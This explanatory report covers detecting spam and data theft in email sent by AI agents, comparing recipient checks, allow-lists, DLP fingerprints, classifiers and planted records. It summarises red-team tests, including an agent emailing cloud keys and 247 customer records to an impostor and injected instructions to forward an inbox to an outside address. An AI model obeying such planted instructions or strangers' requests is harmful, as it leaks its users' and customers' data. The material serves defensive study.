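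Running a large model on every message is also slow and expensive. Cloudflare's *From reactive to proactive* (2026) describes how the company's email security service instead uses language models to tag examples of unwanted mail by category. Engineers then use the tagged messages to train a smaller classifier for one category, phishing written to look like sales outreach. The service weighs the classifier's score alongside the sender's reputation, the behaviour of links and past activity. Users reported an average of 965 missed messages of this kind per day in the third quarter of 2025 and 769 in the fourth, a fall of about 20%. Cloudflare says reports fell by two-thirds in the first quarter of 2026. These figures are encouraging, but reports would also fall if attackers sent less of this mail or if users stopped reporting it.

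Intent is a weaker signal for spam than for fraud. A request for a password is suspicious in itself, but whether an offer of web design is spam depends largely on whether the recipient agreed to receive it, which a model can't learn from the text. A spammer can also attempt prompt injection by including instructions for the model to classify the message as harmless.

### How much spam is AI-written?

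The most widely quoted estimate of AI-generated spam comes from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda. They estimated that by April 2025 AI had generated 51% of the spam in their data and 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes the research, and Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) summarises it.

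Nobody could say for certain which of the real emails were AI-written, so the researchers assumed that people had written nearly all the mail sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a detector flagged one of these older emails as AI-written, they counted it as a false positive. They calibrated three detection methods using the older mail and AI-written emails they had generated themselves, then applied the methods to mail from February 2022 to April 2025.

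The share of messages that a detector flags is not quite the share that AI wrote. If f is the detector's false positive rate, r its recall and q the share it flags, the true share is

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

If f were 1% and r were 90% (invented values), a flagged share of 51% would mean a true share of about 56%. Missed AI text therefore pushes the estimate down, and the researchers describe 51% as a conservative minimum from their most precise method. Barracuda's summary gives no margin of error. The calibration would also be less accurate if people's own writing had changed since 2022, for instance by picking up phrases from AI text.

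The sample also limits the estimate because it consists of mail that Barracuda had detected, mostly sent to recipients in countries where English is widely spoken. If AI-written spam gets past filters more often than other spam, its true share would be higher than its share of the detected mail. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Columbia's own news story, applies the figure to all spam, which goes further than the data support.

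ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports a later, higher figure from Kaseya, a software company, which claims that 83% of phishing emails use AI content "in some way". Kaseya attributes this to unspecified industry research. The figure covers phishing instead of all spam, and it may include emails where AI only corrected the grammar, so the difference between 51% and 83% can't be read as growth.

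### AI authorship as evidence of misuse

Signs of AI authorship are almost useless for identifying spam in an agent's mail, because the agent's harmless messages are also written by AI. In a mailbox that people and agents share, these signs might show whether a person or an agent wrote a message, but not whether the user wanted it sent.

AI-text detectors are not much better for screening mail in general. Suppose 20 of 10,020 messages are spam, AI wrote 51% of the spam and 30% of the harmless mail, and a detector recognises AI text perfectly. It would flag about ten spam messages and 3,000 harmless ones, and miss about half the spam. Only about 0.3% of the flagged messages would be spam, compared with 0.2% of messages chosen at random.

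Some spam filters already make many errors on harmless AI-written mail. For *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, researchers at Teesside University sent 63 AI-written phishing emails through three mail services. Yahoo blocked 90% of the phishing, but it also marked 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam. Outlook let through all the legitimate emails and 96% of the phishing. These rates alone don't prove that Yahoo's filter reacted to AI style, since an unfamiliar sending account can also trigger a filter. Still, a strict filter could block much of the mail that an honest operator's agent writes to customers.

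### Does AI weaken behavioural detection?

Proofpoint, an email security company, argues that AI is making unusual behaviour a less reliable warning sign, and that filters should instead assess the intent behind each message (The Hacker News, *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports*, 2026). Proofpoint sells intent-based detection, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

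Its main example is a campaign against more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each agent heard from a different account about a different property, in different words, but every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. The senders had no history with the agents, so a filter had nothing to compare them with. In one conversation, the meeting link was a genuine Google address that redirected to an unrelated site. A filter that checked only the visible domain would have missed the redirect. One that followed it could have compared the final destination with those in the other conversations.

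The example shows only that a filter can fail when it judges each new sender separately, which is a narrower claim than Proofpoint's. The campaign still left behavioural evidence, since more than 30 strangers wrote to one company and all of them moved to the same request. One enquiry arrived at 2:58 a.m. and was followed by a meeting invitation 13 minutes later. Reading for intent would not have helped at the start either, because the first messages were ordinary questions about prices and viewings, and the suspicious request came only later. Proofpoint's list of fading "behavioral" signals also includes awkward language, which is a feature of the text and tells us little about sending patterns.

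*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* supports part of the argument. Researchers automatically collected personal information about 7,700 people and generated an email for each of them. The personalised emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, at minimal extra cost, so attackers have good reason to stop using templates. However, the study did not compare behavioural filters with intent-based ones.

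Research from Columbia and Barracuda suggests a smaller change in tactics. The researchers found no significant difference in urgency between AI-written and human-written attack emails, and concluded that attackers mainly used AI to polish their language and produce variants. That favours detectors that look for the request, but it gives no reason to think that sending patterns have become less informative. Cofense takes nearly the opposite view to Proofpoint. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year*, Cofense maintains that behavioural context and human review after delivery expose threats that filters miss. Cofense also sells phishing defence, so its view is no more independent than Proofpoint's.

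A fair test would run both kinds of detector on the same AI-written campaigns and the same harmless mail, but neither company's evidence comes from such a test. Proofpoint's argument is weaker for an agent's outgoing mail, because the sending service has the account's history even when the recipient's filter does not. Rewording messages doesn't turn strangers into known contacts, and it doesn't reduce the number of recipients or the complaint rate.

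## What does an unusual recipient reveal?

A thief who steals data through an agent's email access has to receive it somewhere. Unless they already control a mailbox that the account writes to, they need an address that is new to the account. The sending service or the agent's software can check for new addresses before a message leaves. This check can help detect a theft that needs only one email, which is hard to detect by counting messages or grouping similar ones.

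### Checks on a single address

The basic check is whether the account has written to the address before. A detector can run the same check on the address's domain. *That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) treats a new address at an organisation the user often writes to as less suspicious than one at an unknown domain. This reasoning doesn't work for public webmail, because having emailed a hundred Gmail users is no reason to trust another Gmail address.

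A detector can also check whether the address is outside the organisation. An external address alone is weak evidence, because most businesses routinely write to outsiders. A personal webmail address is more suspicious when the message contains company files, but employees sometimes send work home, and many small traders use webmail for business.

A lookalike domain imitates a familiar one, for example by replacing the letter "l" with the digit "1". A detector can find these by flagging new domains that are only one or two single-character changes away from a known one, though very short names will often match by accident. An impostor can instead put a colleague's name in front of an ordinary webmail address. Comparing the displayed name with the staff directory would catch this.

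Harmless mail often goes to new recipients. An agent that sends 40 messages a day, 10% of them to new recipients, makes 80 first contacts in a month of 20 working days. If one of the 80 is a theft, a reviewer who checks them all will find it, but the precision is only about 1%. Checking only personal webmail addresses would take less time, but would miss a thief who receives the data at a domain they registered.

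### Unusual combinations of recipients

Sometimes the account knows every recipient but has never written to them together. An email to two rival bidders is an example, and a first-contact check would miss it. The recipient likelihood score is designed for such cases. If R is the new message's set of recipients and H is the set from an earlier message, the score is

L(R) = max over H of |R ∩ H| / |R ∪ H|

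This applies the Jaccard similarity, the measure used above for word sequences, to recipients. The detector keeps the highest value among the earlier messages.

Suppose the account once wrote to {A, B, C} and now writes to {A, B, X}. Two of the four recipients appear on both messages, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5 if no earlier message is a closer match.

| New message to | Closest earlier message to | Score |
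|---|---|---:|
| A, B and the stranger X | A, B and C | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| A and D, both known but never together | A alone | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 20 colleagues and the stranger X | the same 20 colleagues | 20/21 = 0.95 |
| The stranger X alone | none that includes X | 0 |

The score can't distinguish a stranger from a familiar person in an unfamiliar group, since the first two messages both score 0.50. It also works poorly on long recipient lists, where adding one outsider hardly lowers it. A detector should therefore also check whether each recipient, including anyone blind-copied, is a first-time contact.

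With only one recipient, the score adds very little. It is 1 if the account has written to that address alone before, 0 if it has never written to it, and in between if the address has appeared only in groups. The most useful check for a theft to a single address is whether the account has written to that address before.

### Hijacked accounts at 92 organisations

The main large study to use this score, *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019), is about people's accounts. It analysed 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations, all Barracuda customers, to find lateral phishing, in which an attacker sends phishing emails from a hijacked employee account. It concentrated on messages with malicious links.

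The researchers trained their detector on mail that 52 of the organisations sent between April and June 2018. They tested it on mail sent between July and October by those organisations and 40 others that were not in the training data. This design is realistic because a working detector must also handle later mail and unfamiliar senders. The detector was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The weights below come from the model itself and estimate how much each feature contributed.

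| Feature | What the detector measures | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Global link reputation | How unpopular the least popular linked domain is | 0.42 |
| Number of recipients | Distinct addresses in To, Cc and Bcc | 0.34 |
| Recipient likelihood score | Similarity to the closest recipient set in any employee's mail from the past month | 0.17 |
| Keywords | Whether the text has any of about 150 phrases common in phishing | 0.06 |
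| Local link reputation | On how many days in the past month employees sent links to the same domain | 0.01 |

The score uses mail from every employee, so an address that one department writes to counts as familiar for the whole company. That should reduce false alarms, but it would also help a thief who had corresponded with any employee. The one-month window causes more false alarms, because an accountant whom the company contacts once a year will look new each time.

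Ho and colleagues counted attacks by incident, treating all emails with the same sender and subject as one. In the test period, the detector found 96 of 110 known incidents, a recall of 87.3%, and nobody had reported 49 of those 96. It raised 316 false alarms on 87.4 million emails, or under four per million. Precision was 23.3%, so about three in four alerts were wrong, but alerts were so rare that 44 organisations had no false alarms in four months. The true recall is probably lower, because the 110 incidents exclude attacks that neither users nor detectors noticed. The researchers acknowledge that their data are biased towards attacks with many recipients.

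These results don't show how well the method would detect data theft, and the researchers did not test it on AI agents. A stolen contract might be emailed to a single recipient with no link, and the two features with the most weight would then show nothing unusual. The single recipient might even make the detector more likely to classify the email as harmless. In the reported attacks that shaped the detector's design, 95% of the hijacked accounts had emailed at least 25 people.

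Phishers and data thieves also choose recipients differently. Of the 154 hijacked accounts in the study, 44 sent phishing to at least a third of the people the account had recently written to. Phishers target these people because they trust the sender, but a thief gains little by sending them stolen data if he can't read their mail. An account's first email to a recipient should therefore be a better signal of data theft than of lateral phishing, although the study did not measure this.

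A detector that relies mainly on patterns of contact can also raise many false alarms. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier system that looked for hijacked accounts in the network of who writes to whom. Its false positive rate was between 20% and 40%, which would mean thousands of false alerts a day at many organisations.

### Profiles of a sender's habits

Stringhini and Thonnard's IdentityMailer takes a broader approach, comparing each outgoing email with a profile of the account owner. The profile covers writing habits, such as punctuation and words like "although", and composition habits, such as attaching files, adding a signature or sending at certain hours. It also covers interaction habits, which are the addresses and domains the person usually writes to. The system learns the profile by comparing the user's emails with other people's, so it gives little weight to habits that everyone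 shares.

When an email doesn't fit the profile, IdentityMailer holds it until the user confirms their identity, for instance by entering a code sent to a device they own. The system then sends the email and adds it to the profile, which should prevent similar false alarms later. If the user can't confirm their identity, the system discards the email.

The researchers built profiles for 148 people from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from executives at the American energy company. They then changed the From field of real spam and phishing emails so that each of these people appeared to have sent them. The detection rate was above 90% for users who had sent at least 1,000 emails, and about 80% for those who had sent only 200.

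False positives were common. A user with 1,000 sent emails would have to confirm about one in every 12 messages by entering a code, and a user with 8,000 about one in 58. At 33 emails a day, which the researchers give as typical for an office worker, a user would enter nearly three codes a day at first and later about one every two days. Ho and colleagues call false positive rates of 1% to 10% untenable in practice. However, their alerts go to security staff, while an IdentityMailer alert only requires the sender to enter a code. The codes would cause more trouble for an agent that is supposed to work unattended.

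The test reveals little about recipient checks. The malicious emails came from real scams, so their style and subject matter probably differed sharply from an Enron executive's mail. When the researchers readdressed the targeted phishing emails to the supposed sender's colleagues, detection did not get worse for any of the 148 users. The detector seems to have caught these emails mainly because they departed from the sender's other habits.

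### Which habits still matter when an agent writes?

Stringhini and Thonnard foresaw a similar problem when assistants write emails for executives. IdentityMailer would correctly detect a different writer but raise a false alarm, so they suggested learning a separate profile for each person who uses the account. The same solution suits an agent that shares a mailbox with its user, provided the agent's software records which messages the agent sent.

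Writing style is of little use in the agent's own profile, since one model writes all its messages. Even for people, a detector that used only writing habits wrongly flagged 22% of emails from users with 1,000 sent messages. Style might still expose a hijacker who bypasses the agent and writes emails directly. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) proposes a monitor that estimates whether AI wrote each email and how closely the style matches the sender's past writing. A hijacker could defeat this monitor by using a similar language model. The operator could also trigger it by accident by switching to a new model, which may suddenly change the agent's style.

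The time an email is sent is weak evidence of misuse, even when the account belongs to a person. Ho and colleagues examined 165 incidents from accounts that had been active in the previous month. In 147 of them, the attacker sent mail within the account's usual range of hours, and these attacks were spread across the day much like the owner's mail. An agent may answer mail whenever it arrives, so a 3 a.m. message from an agent's account is even weaker evidence.

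Composition habits should be more useful. If an agent has sent only short text replies for months, a spreadsheet attachment is a clear change, whatever the cause. Interaction habits should also remain useful, because they depend on the agent's job rather than its prose. An agent that sends invoices to 60 customers has little reason to write to an address that isn't in the customer records.

The confirmation step also needs to change. If the code goes to a mailbox the agent can read, an agent under an attacker's influence could enter it. Even a code sent to a separate phone proves only that the account's owner is present. An owner who knows the agent is working may confirm without realising where the message is going, so the request should show the actual recipient and any attachments.

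### The "Pinchy" test

Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes a theft in which the recipient was a stranger, but the message was a reply. Varonis, a data security company, built an agent called Pinchy on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and connected it to a Gmail inbox in a Google Workspace account. The inbox held realistic but synthetic business data. The researchers ran four phishing scenarios, each with "Generic" and "Strict" instructions, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as the underlying models.

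In the first scenario, an attacker posing as the team lead, Dan, used an outside Gmail address to request access to a test system during a supposed emergency. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database connection details and server login credentials. In the second, the attacker casually asked for that week's customer export to finish a presentation from home. Pinchy sent the records of 247 customers, including contact details and contract dates.

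The agent failed both scenarios under both sets of instructions, even though the Strict version told it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. It did better when the deception was technical. It stopped before authorising a malicious app disguised as a timesheet service, and Varonis reports that the models consistently recognised attempts to impersonate Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud service. Agents may therefore catch some lookalike domains on their own, but this one did not catch a stranger using a colleague's name.

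Varonis, which sells data security products, marked the first two scenarios as failures and gave partial credit for the other two. It reports no success rate over repeated trials, so the test is good evidence that this kind of theft can happen, but not of how often it does. By contrast, *ClawSafety* (2026) reports that the AI agents it tested rejected requests from unknown addresses however the attacker worded them, while requests for data succeeded most often when they came from a team lead or direct manager. Since agents treated strangers so differently in the two tests, an operator shouldn't rely on the model to refuse strangers' requests.

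### Where the history should stop

Varonis recommends that an agent should not start correspondence with a new address, or should need human approval for any first-time send. The details of such a rule matter because the attacker wrote to Pinchy first in both thefts. If the detector counts incoming mail as history, the false Dan is already a known contact by the time Pinchy replies.

The history should therefore stop just before the message that triggered the reply. If that message arrived at time t, and H(t) is the set of addresses the account had written to before t, then a recipient x is new when

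x ∉ H(t)

Under this rule, Pinchy's replies would count as first contact. The new-recipient share used to detect spam instead counts people who wrote to the agent first as known recipients, so a detector for both harms needs two versions of the sending history.

An attacker can still defeat this cut-off by asking a harmless question, getting a harmless answer, and requesting the data in a second message. By then the account has written to the attacker, who is therefore in H(t). It would help to end the history before the first message of the exchange, or to add a new contact only after a person approves it. Both cause more false alarms in the first weeks of a genuine business relationship.

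*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how a conversation can lead up to a disclosure. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent called Ash, complained about lost emails, rejected its suggestions and accused it of breaching his privacy. He then claimed that time was running out and asked for a list of all emails since the previous day. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the text of nine unrelated emails. He was already a contact by then, so a check for new contacts alone would not have flagged him.

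No cut-off for flagging unusual recipients helps if the thief controls a mailbox the account has written to for years. If the thief sent a request from a manager's hijacked account, the agent would reply to a familiar address, and *ClawSafety* found that agents were most likely to comply with requests from managers.

### Agents that answer strangers

An agent that handles customer enquiries routinely emails people for the first time. If it answers 500 people a day and 450 of them have never written before, a first-contact check would flag 450 replies, nearly all harmless, and the reviewers would soon stop reading them.

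A more useful check for such an agent is whether the reply goes to anyone other than the person who wrote in, which is unusual and easy to detect. When the reply contains information from a customer's record, the detector can also compare the recipient's address with the one in that record. This would flag a stranger who asks for a customer's order history, but also some genuine customers who write from a second address.

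The recipient check still offers no protection when the person requesting the data also receives it and has no record to compare against. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher contacted an agent called Jarvis over Discord and claimed to need help with a project. The agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number that was in one of its owner's emails. But when asked for the full email, it disclosed all of it, including the Social Security number and bank account details. A monitor that covered only outgoing email would have missed this because it happened in a chat.

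Limiting what the agent can read is safer here than trying to judge each stranger. Varonis recommends basing the agent's access on where the request came from, so that an email from an unverified outsider doesn't let the agent read the whole customer database. An agent that can open only the record of the customer it is answering can't send a stranger the details of 247 others.

### Lists of allowed recipients

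Some agents only ever need to write to a few people. An agent that sends a daily sales report to five managers can have a fixed list of five addresses, and its software can block email to any other address. This requires no email history or statistical model. A blocked attempt is also a strong sign that something is wrong, because the agent has tried to write to someone its job doesn't involve.

The list of allowed recipients has to match addresses exactly. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) gives the example rule that the recipient must be on the work email list, and its prototype tests each part of a tool call against a text pattern. A careless pattern that accepts any address containing "company.example" would also accept one at "company.example.attacker.example". When the prototype denies a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. The agent stops after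 up to ten failures. Repeated attempts to reach the same unknown address would be worth reporting to a person before the agent reaches that limit.

An agent with more varied work needs a list that changes with the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules about which tools the agent may call and with what recipients, amounts or other values. A separate program checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to follow a to-do list, which tells it to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The rules allow a Slack message to the user but no emails, so the program blocks the theft and the agent can still finish the task.

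An agent may discover new recipients as it works, but an attacker can supply addresses in the same way. Progent checks changes to the agent's rules with a logical solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits more than another. It automatically applies changes that narrow the rules and requires approval for changes that widen them. The operator can have a person decide on the widening changes, reject them all or approve them all, though approving them all would let a manipulated model add the attacker's address.

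On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks that includes prompt injection attacks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Shi and colleagues measured the whole system, which restricts every tool the agent can use, so a list of email recipients alone may not do as well.

*Environment Steering* (2026) ordinarily allows the agent to send email only to the recipient the original task authorised. But some tasks require the agent to take an address from an email. For a meeting invitation, the paper's example rule accepts an address that appears in a meeting request, unless a prompt injection planted it there. Checking the address against a list isn't enough to apply this rule, because something has to judge whether the address is part of a genuine request.

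An allowed recipient may also receive more than they should. *ClawSafety* found that the most effective attacks left the agent's action the same and changed only what it included. If the daily sales report goes to the usual five managers with a column of customers' bank details added, every recipient check will pass it.

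## Can stolen data be recognised inside an outgoing message?

Recipient checks can't catch bank details added to a routine sales report, so a detector also has to examine the message's contents. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing material for sensitive data. It is good at finding copied text and data with a fixed format, but much worse at recognising summaries, which agents routinely write.

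### Card numbers and other patterns

The simplest DLP method searches for text in a known format. Payment-card numbers also have a built-in check, the Luhn checksum, which works as follows:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is above 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10.

In the well-known test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, doubling turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s. The other eight 1s stay as they are. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, so the number passes.

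The checksum catches typing errors, but it can't show that a number belongs to a card. Whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one final digit makes the total divisible by 10, so one in ten random 16-digit strings passes. If an online shop's agent sent 1,000 messages, each with a random 16-digit order number, about 100 of those numbers would pass.

DLP software therefore looks at the surrounding text too. Under the rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a number that fits the card pattern and passes the checksum gets only low confidence, unless a card-related keyword or an expiry date appears within 300 characters, which raises it to high. But the keywords include "transaction" and "reference number", which are common in order confirmations, so an order number that happens to fit the pattern and pass the checksum could still get high confidence.

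Context matters even more for identifiers that have no checksum. In an example from Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, a keyword must appear within 250 characters of an eight-digit Argentine identity number for the match to get medium confidence.

### Matching against a protected list

An organisation can avoid most accidental matches by giving the detector a list of the values it wants to protect. In Microsoft's version, the organisation combines its data with a salt, an extra value that makes the originals harder to guess, and uploads only the resulting hashes. The detector finds text that looks like a card number, hashes it the same way and looks for the result in the uploaded table. Microsoft's *Create and manage exact data match sensitive info types* calls the card number the primary element, and supporting elements nearby increase confidence in the match.

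If the table held a million card numbers, a random 16-digit order number would have about a one in ten billion chance of matching one of them. Exact matching should therefore cause very few false alarms, as Microsoft claims. However, it can't recognise the data of a customer who joined after the last upload. It also matches only exact values, so "owes just under two thousand pounds" would not match a stored balance of £1,984.20.

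### Why fingerprints miss summaries

Document fingerprints extend matching to whole passages, using the same kind of overlapping word sequences used to detect near-duplicate spam. As Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai explain in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting* (2013), the software splits each confidential document into sequences and stores their hashes. It then splits and hashes each outgoing message in the same way, and flags any message that shares enough hashes with a confidential document.

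Suppose a confidential plan contains this invented paragraph:

> Northgate will close the Leeds warehouse in March and move its 140 staff to Hull. The board has set aside two million pounds for redundancy pay and will tell employees on 12 January.

The paragraph has 33 words, and so 31 three-word sequences. If someone pastes it into an email and changes "employees" to "staff", 28 of the 31 sequences survive, or 90%. An agent's summary might read:

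> Northgate is shutting its Leeds site this spring and sending the 140 staff to Hull. It has budgeted £2m for severance and will break the news in mid-January.

This reveals nearly everything, but the only sequences it shares with the original are "140 staff to" and "staff to Hull", which is 2 of 31, or 6%. A French translation would share none.

Microsoft advises administrators to lower the matching threshold if they see many misses and raise it if they see many false alarms. A threshold low enough to catch this summary would also flag ordinary mail that shares a few stock phrases. In an example from Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai, an invitation to play poker has the same signature block as a confidential email.

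They therefore allow gaps in the word sequences and sort the words in each one alphabetically, which should make it easier to match text that has been reordered or had a few words replaced with synonyms. A summary that replaces most of the words still leaves little to match. They also discard sequences that appear in ordinary documents.

Fingerprints also have trouble with some attachments. Microsoft designed its version mainly for standard forms, and says it can't check some files, including those that are password-protected, contain only images or are over 4 MB. Microsoft claims that the more lenient settings miss few or no matching documents, but gives no measurements.

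These gaps matter more with agents because rewriting takes them no extra effort. Proofpoint's *Agentic AI Is Amplifying Human-Centric Data Loss* gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to summarise a quarterly forecast and send it to the project team. If the assistant picks a wrong recipient, the forecast leaks as a summary even though nobody was trying to evade a detector. An injected request for "a quick summary of this week's contracts" would have the same effect. Proofpoint sells an alternative to content inspection, but the example is realistic.

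### Sensitivity labels and trained classifiers

A sensitivity label marks a file as confidential, and the mail service can then refuse to send that file outside the organisation. The label can remain after another program compresses the file. But when an agent reads a labelled file and writes a new email about it, the email won't have the label unless the agent's software tracks which source each passage came from.

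A trained classifier learns from examples of confidential and ordinary documents, then estimates which group a new text resembles. It can recognise a confidential document that nobody has fingerprinted. In 2013, Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai considered such classifiers weak because they needed many training documents, raised many false alarms and missed confidential passages inside mostly ordinary documents. A large language model can now assess whether a message discloses sensitive information, however it is worded, with little or no special training.

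### How much do the detectors miss?

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) make the most direct comparison of detectors in *AgentLeak*. They gave AI agents tasks involving mostly synthetic healthcare, financial, legal and corporate records, then tested several detectors on 1,000 segments of text.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search for planted markers | 8% | 0% |
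| Planted markers and patterns | 18% | 0.2% |
| Language model alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

Pattern matching did badly because 82% of the leaks the benchmark detected were semantic, such as a paraphrased diagnosis. The language model found most of these, but its false alarm rate would be hard to tolerate. In a mailbox with 20 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages, it would flag about 19 of the harmful ones and 620 of the harmless ones, a precision of 3%.

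The false positive rates are uncertain. Adding methods shouldn't reduce false alarms if a match by any of them counts, and the paper elsewhere gives 4.8% for the language model alone. The benchmark also focused on agents' final answers, their messages to each other and their shared memory, so the rates could differ for email.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reused AgentLeak's scenarios but measured recall by type of data. Before tuning, a detector that combined patterns with recognition of names and similar entities had these results:

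| Type of data | Recall |
|---|---:|
| Names, addresses and amounts | 85% |
| Identifiers, such as account numbers and dates of birth | 65% |
| Information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as a diagnosis or legal strategy | 36% |

Some of these gaps were easy to close. For example, adding a rule for local phone numbers raised the share detected from 19.6% to 99.3%. Information without a distinctive format needs a detector that analyses meaning. The researchers' language model detected 39 of 40 such leaks. It raised no false alarms on 20 harmless examples, but with so few examples, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%.

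Recall also depended on where the data appeared. The detector found 85% of identifiers in messages between agents, but only 39% in the arguments of tool calls. An agent sends email by making a tool call, so a monitor should probably extract the body and attachments and scan them as ordinary text.

Exact matching can work much better when the secrets are short codes. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), annotators found 88 outputs that contained an exact match and leaked protected information in full, and only 12 that leaked something useful without an exact match. The secrets included badge numbers and supplier codes, which an agent has little reason to reword.

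Plagiarism research points to the same weakness in text matching. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2026) reports that widely used tools such as Turnitin often miss machine-paraphrased passages. A neural model scored 73% at recognising them, compared with 78% for people. Spotting paraphrased text is an easier task to define than spotting a confidential fact.

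No one appears to have independently measured how often commercial DLP products catch summaries or translations that an agent sends by email, or attachments it creates, such as a spreadsheet with figures from several confidential files. Vendors' claims about these cases are therefore untested.

### Planted records

An organisation can also plant fake data for a thief to take, such as a password that opens nothing or a customer who doesn't exist. No legitimate message should contain the fake password, so finding it in outgoing mail is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. In the AgentLeak test, every match with a planted marker was a real leak.

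Fake customer records are less conclusive, because they will also appear in a legitimate export of the whole customer list to the company's accountant. The organisation can remove them from approved exports or record where they should appear. Either way, a match shows only that data left, so an investigator still has to determine whether someone stole it or sent it by mistake.

The absence of a match says much less. If a thief takes n of N records at random and k of the N are fake, the chance of taking at least one fake is approximately

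1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer records, of which 10 are fake. A theft of 247 records, the number that Varonis' test agent Pinchy gave away, would have about a 22% chance of including a fake. With 100 fakes the chance would be about 92%, but the extra fakes would also get in the way of legitimate work. A thief who takes one contract, or asks for a summary of sales by region, would probably trigger no alert.

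A search for the exact text of a planted secret can also miss a copy that someone has altered or split up. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) therefore combines such a search with a running estimate of how much secret information has leaked during a conversation. The system blocks further output once the estimate reaches a fixed limit. Its tests include 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations, each with four to eight attempts to leak a little at a time. A detector that judged each message separately could miss such gradual theft.

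### Which data do agents give away?

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent handled 16 ordinary requests, such as paying a bill or updating an address. Material it read for these tasks contained an injected instruction to email the user's personal data to an outsider. The instruction had four versions, which asked for a password alone, a password with one or two other items, or other personal data without a password.

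On average, about 20% of the attacks succeeded against most models, and 40% succeeded against Llama-4. Success varied widely with the type of data requested. When the instruction didn't mention a password, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama-4. Attempts to steal only a password always failed, except against Llama-4.

The models disclosed passwords more often when the request also asked for other data. With one other item in the request, GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed the password in three of the 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama-4 in two (12.5%). The other four models still withheld it, even when they disclosed the other item. With two other items, most of the models disclosed some passwords. The researchers found a similar pattern with a wider range of highly sensitive data, including passport and card numbers.

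They also added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. The average success rate was about 15%, although a detailed table lists 11.4%. All six models are now old, so the pattern across data types is more useful than the exact rates.

The researchers' method of counting leaks could make the reported rates too low or too high. Their published code for the wider test searches for the exact value in the agent's output or in its record of tool calls. It would miss a reworded leak, such as "a little under $2,000", and might count a value that the agent showed only to its own user.

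A newer model shows a similar split, though only in messages between agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that Gemini-3.7-Flash passed structured identifiers, such as account numbers, to unauthorised agents at most 3.7% of the time. It passed on internal notes 36.4% of the time and criminal histories 63.6% of the time. Pattern-based detectors are also most likely to miss these two kinds of information.

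A detector that covers only passwords, card numbers and national identity numbers would therefore miss much of what agents are likely to disclose. It should also cover addresses, dates of birth, account balances, internal notes and health information. A balance of $1,810.00 looks the same as a price, so the best check is an exact match with the customer's record, supported by a name or account number nearby. Detecting internal notes and diagnoses requires a language model.

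Credentials still need protection because, as Pinchy's replies showed, models don't reliably withhold them. Searching for known keys takes little effort, and leaking a single key can do more damage than leaking a long list of addresses.

### Sensitive content in legitimate mail

Finding private data in a message doesn't show that the message shouldn't have been sent. An invoice contains the customer's name, address and purchases, and it is supposed to go to that customer. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 invoices and one goes to the wrong person. A detector that recognised private data perfectly would flag all 1,000, with a precision of 0.1%. To find the wrong one, it would also have to check whether each recipient is expected.

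Ogundoyin and Ikram tested how much this knowledge helps. They compared filters on 405 scenarios that they had not used for tuning and counted how many values each filter left readable.

| Filter | Unauthorised values left readable | Authorised values left readable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Presidio, an open-source DLP tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Removal of every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Removal only when the recipient lacks permission | 29.25% | 94.1% |

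Checking the recipient preserved far more legitimate information and let through only slightly more of the rest. But it couldn't make up for poor detection, since the detector had missed 95.5% of the values that still leaked.

The figures for authorised values should be read with caution because they cover only 303 occurrences from ten scenarios, compared with 34,581 unauthorised ones. The paper also reports that 0% of authorised values stayed readable with no filter, which conflicts with its own definition, because nothing would have removed them.

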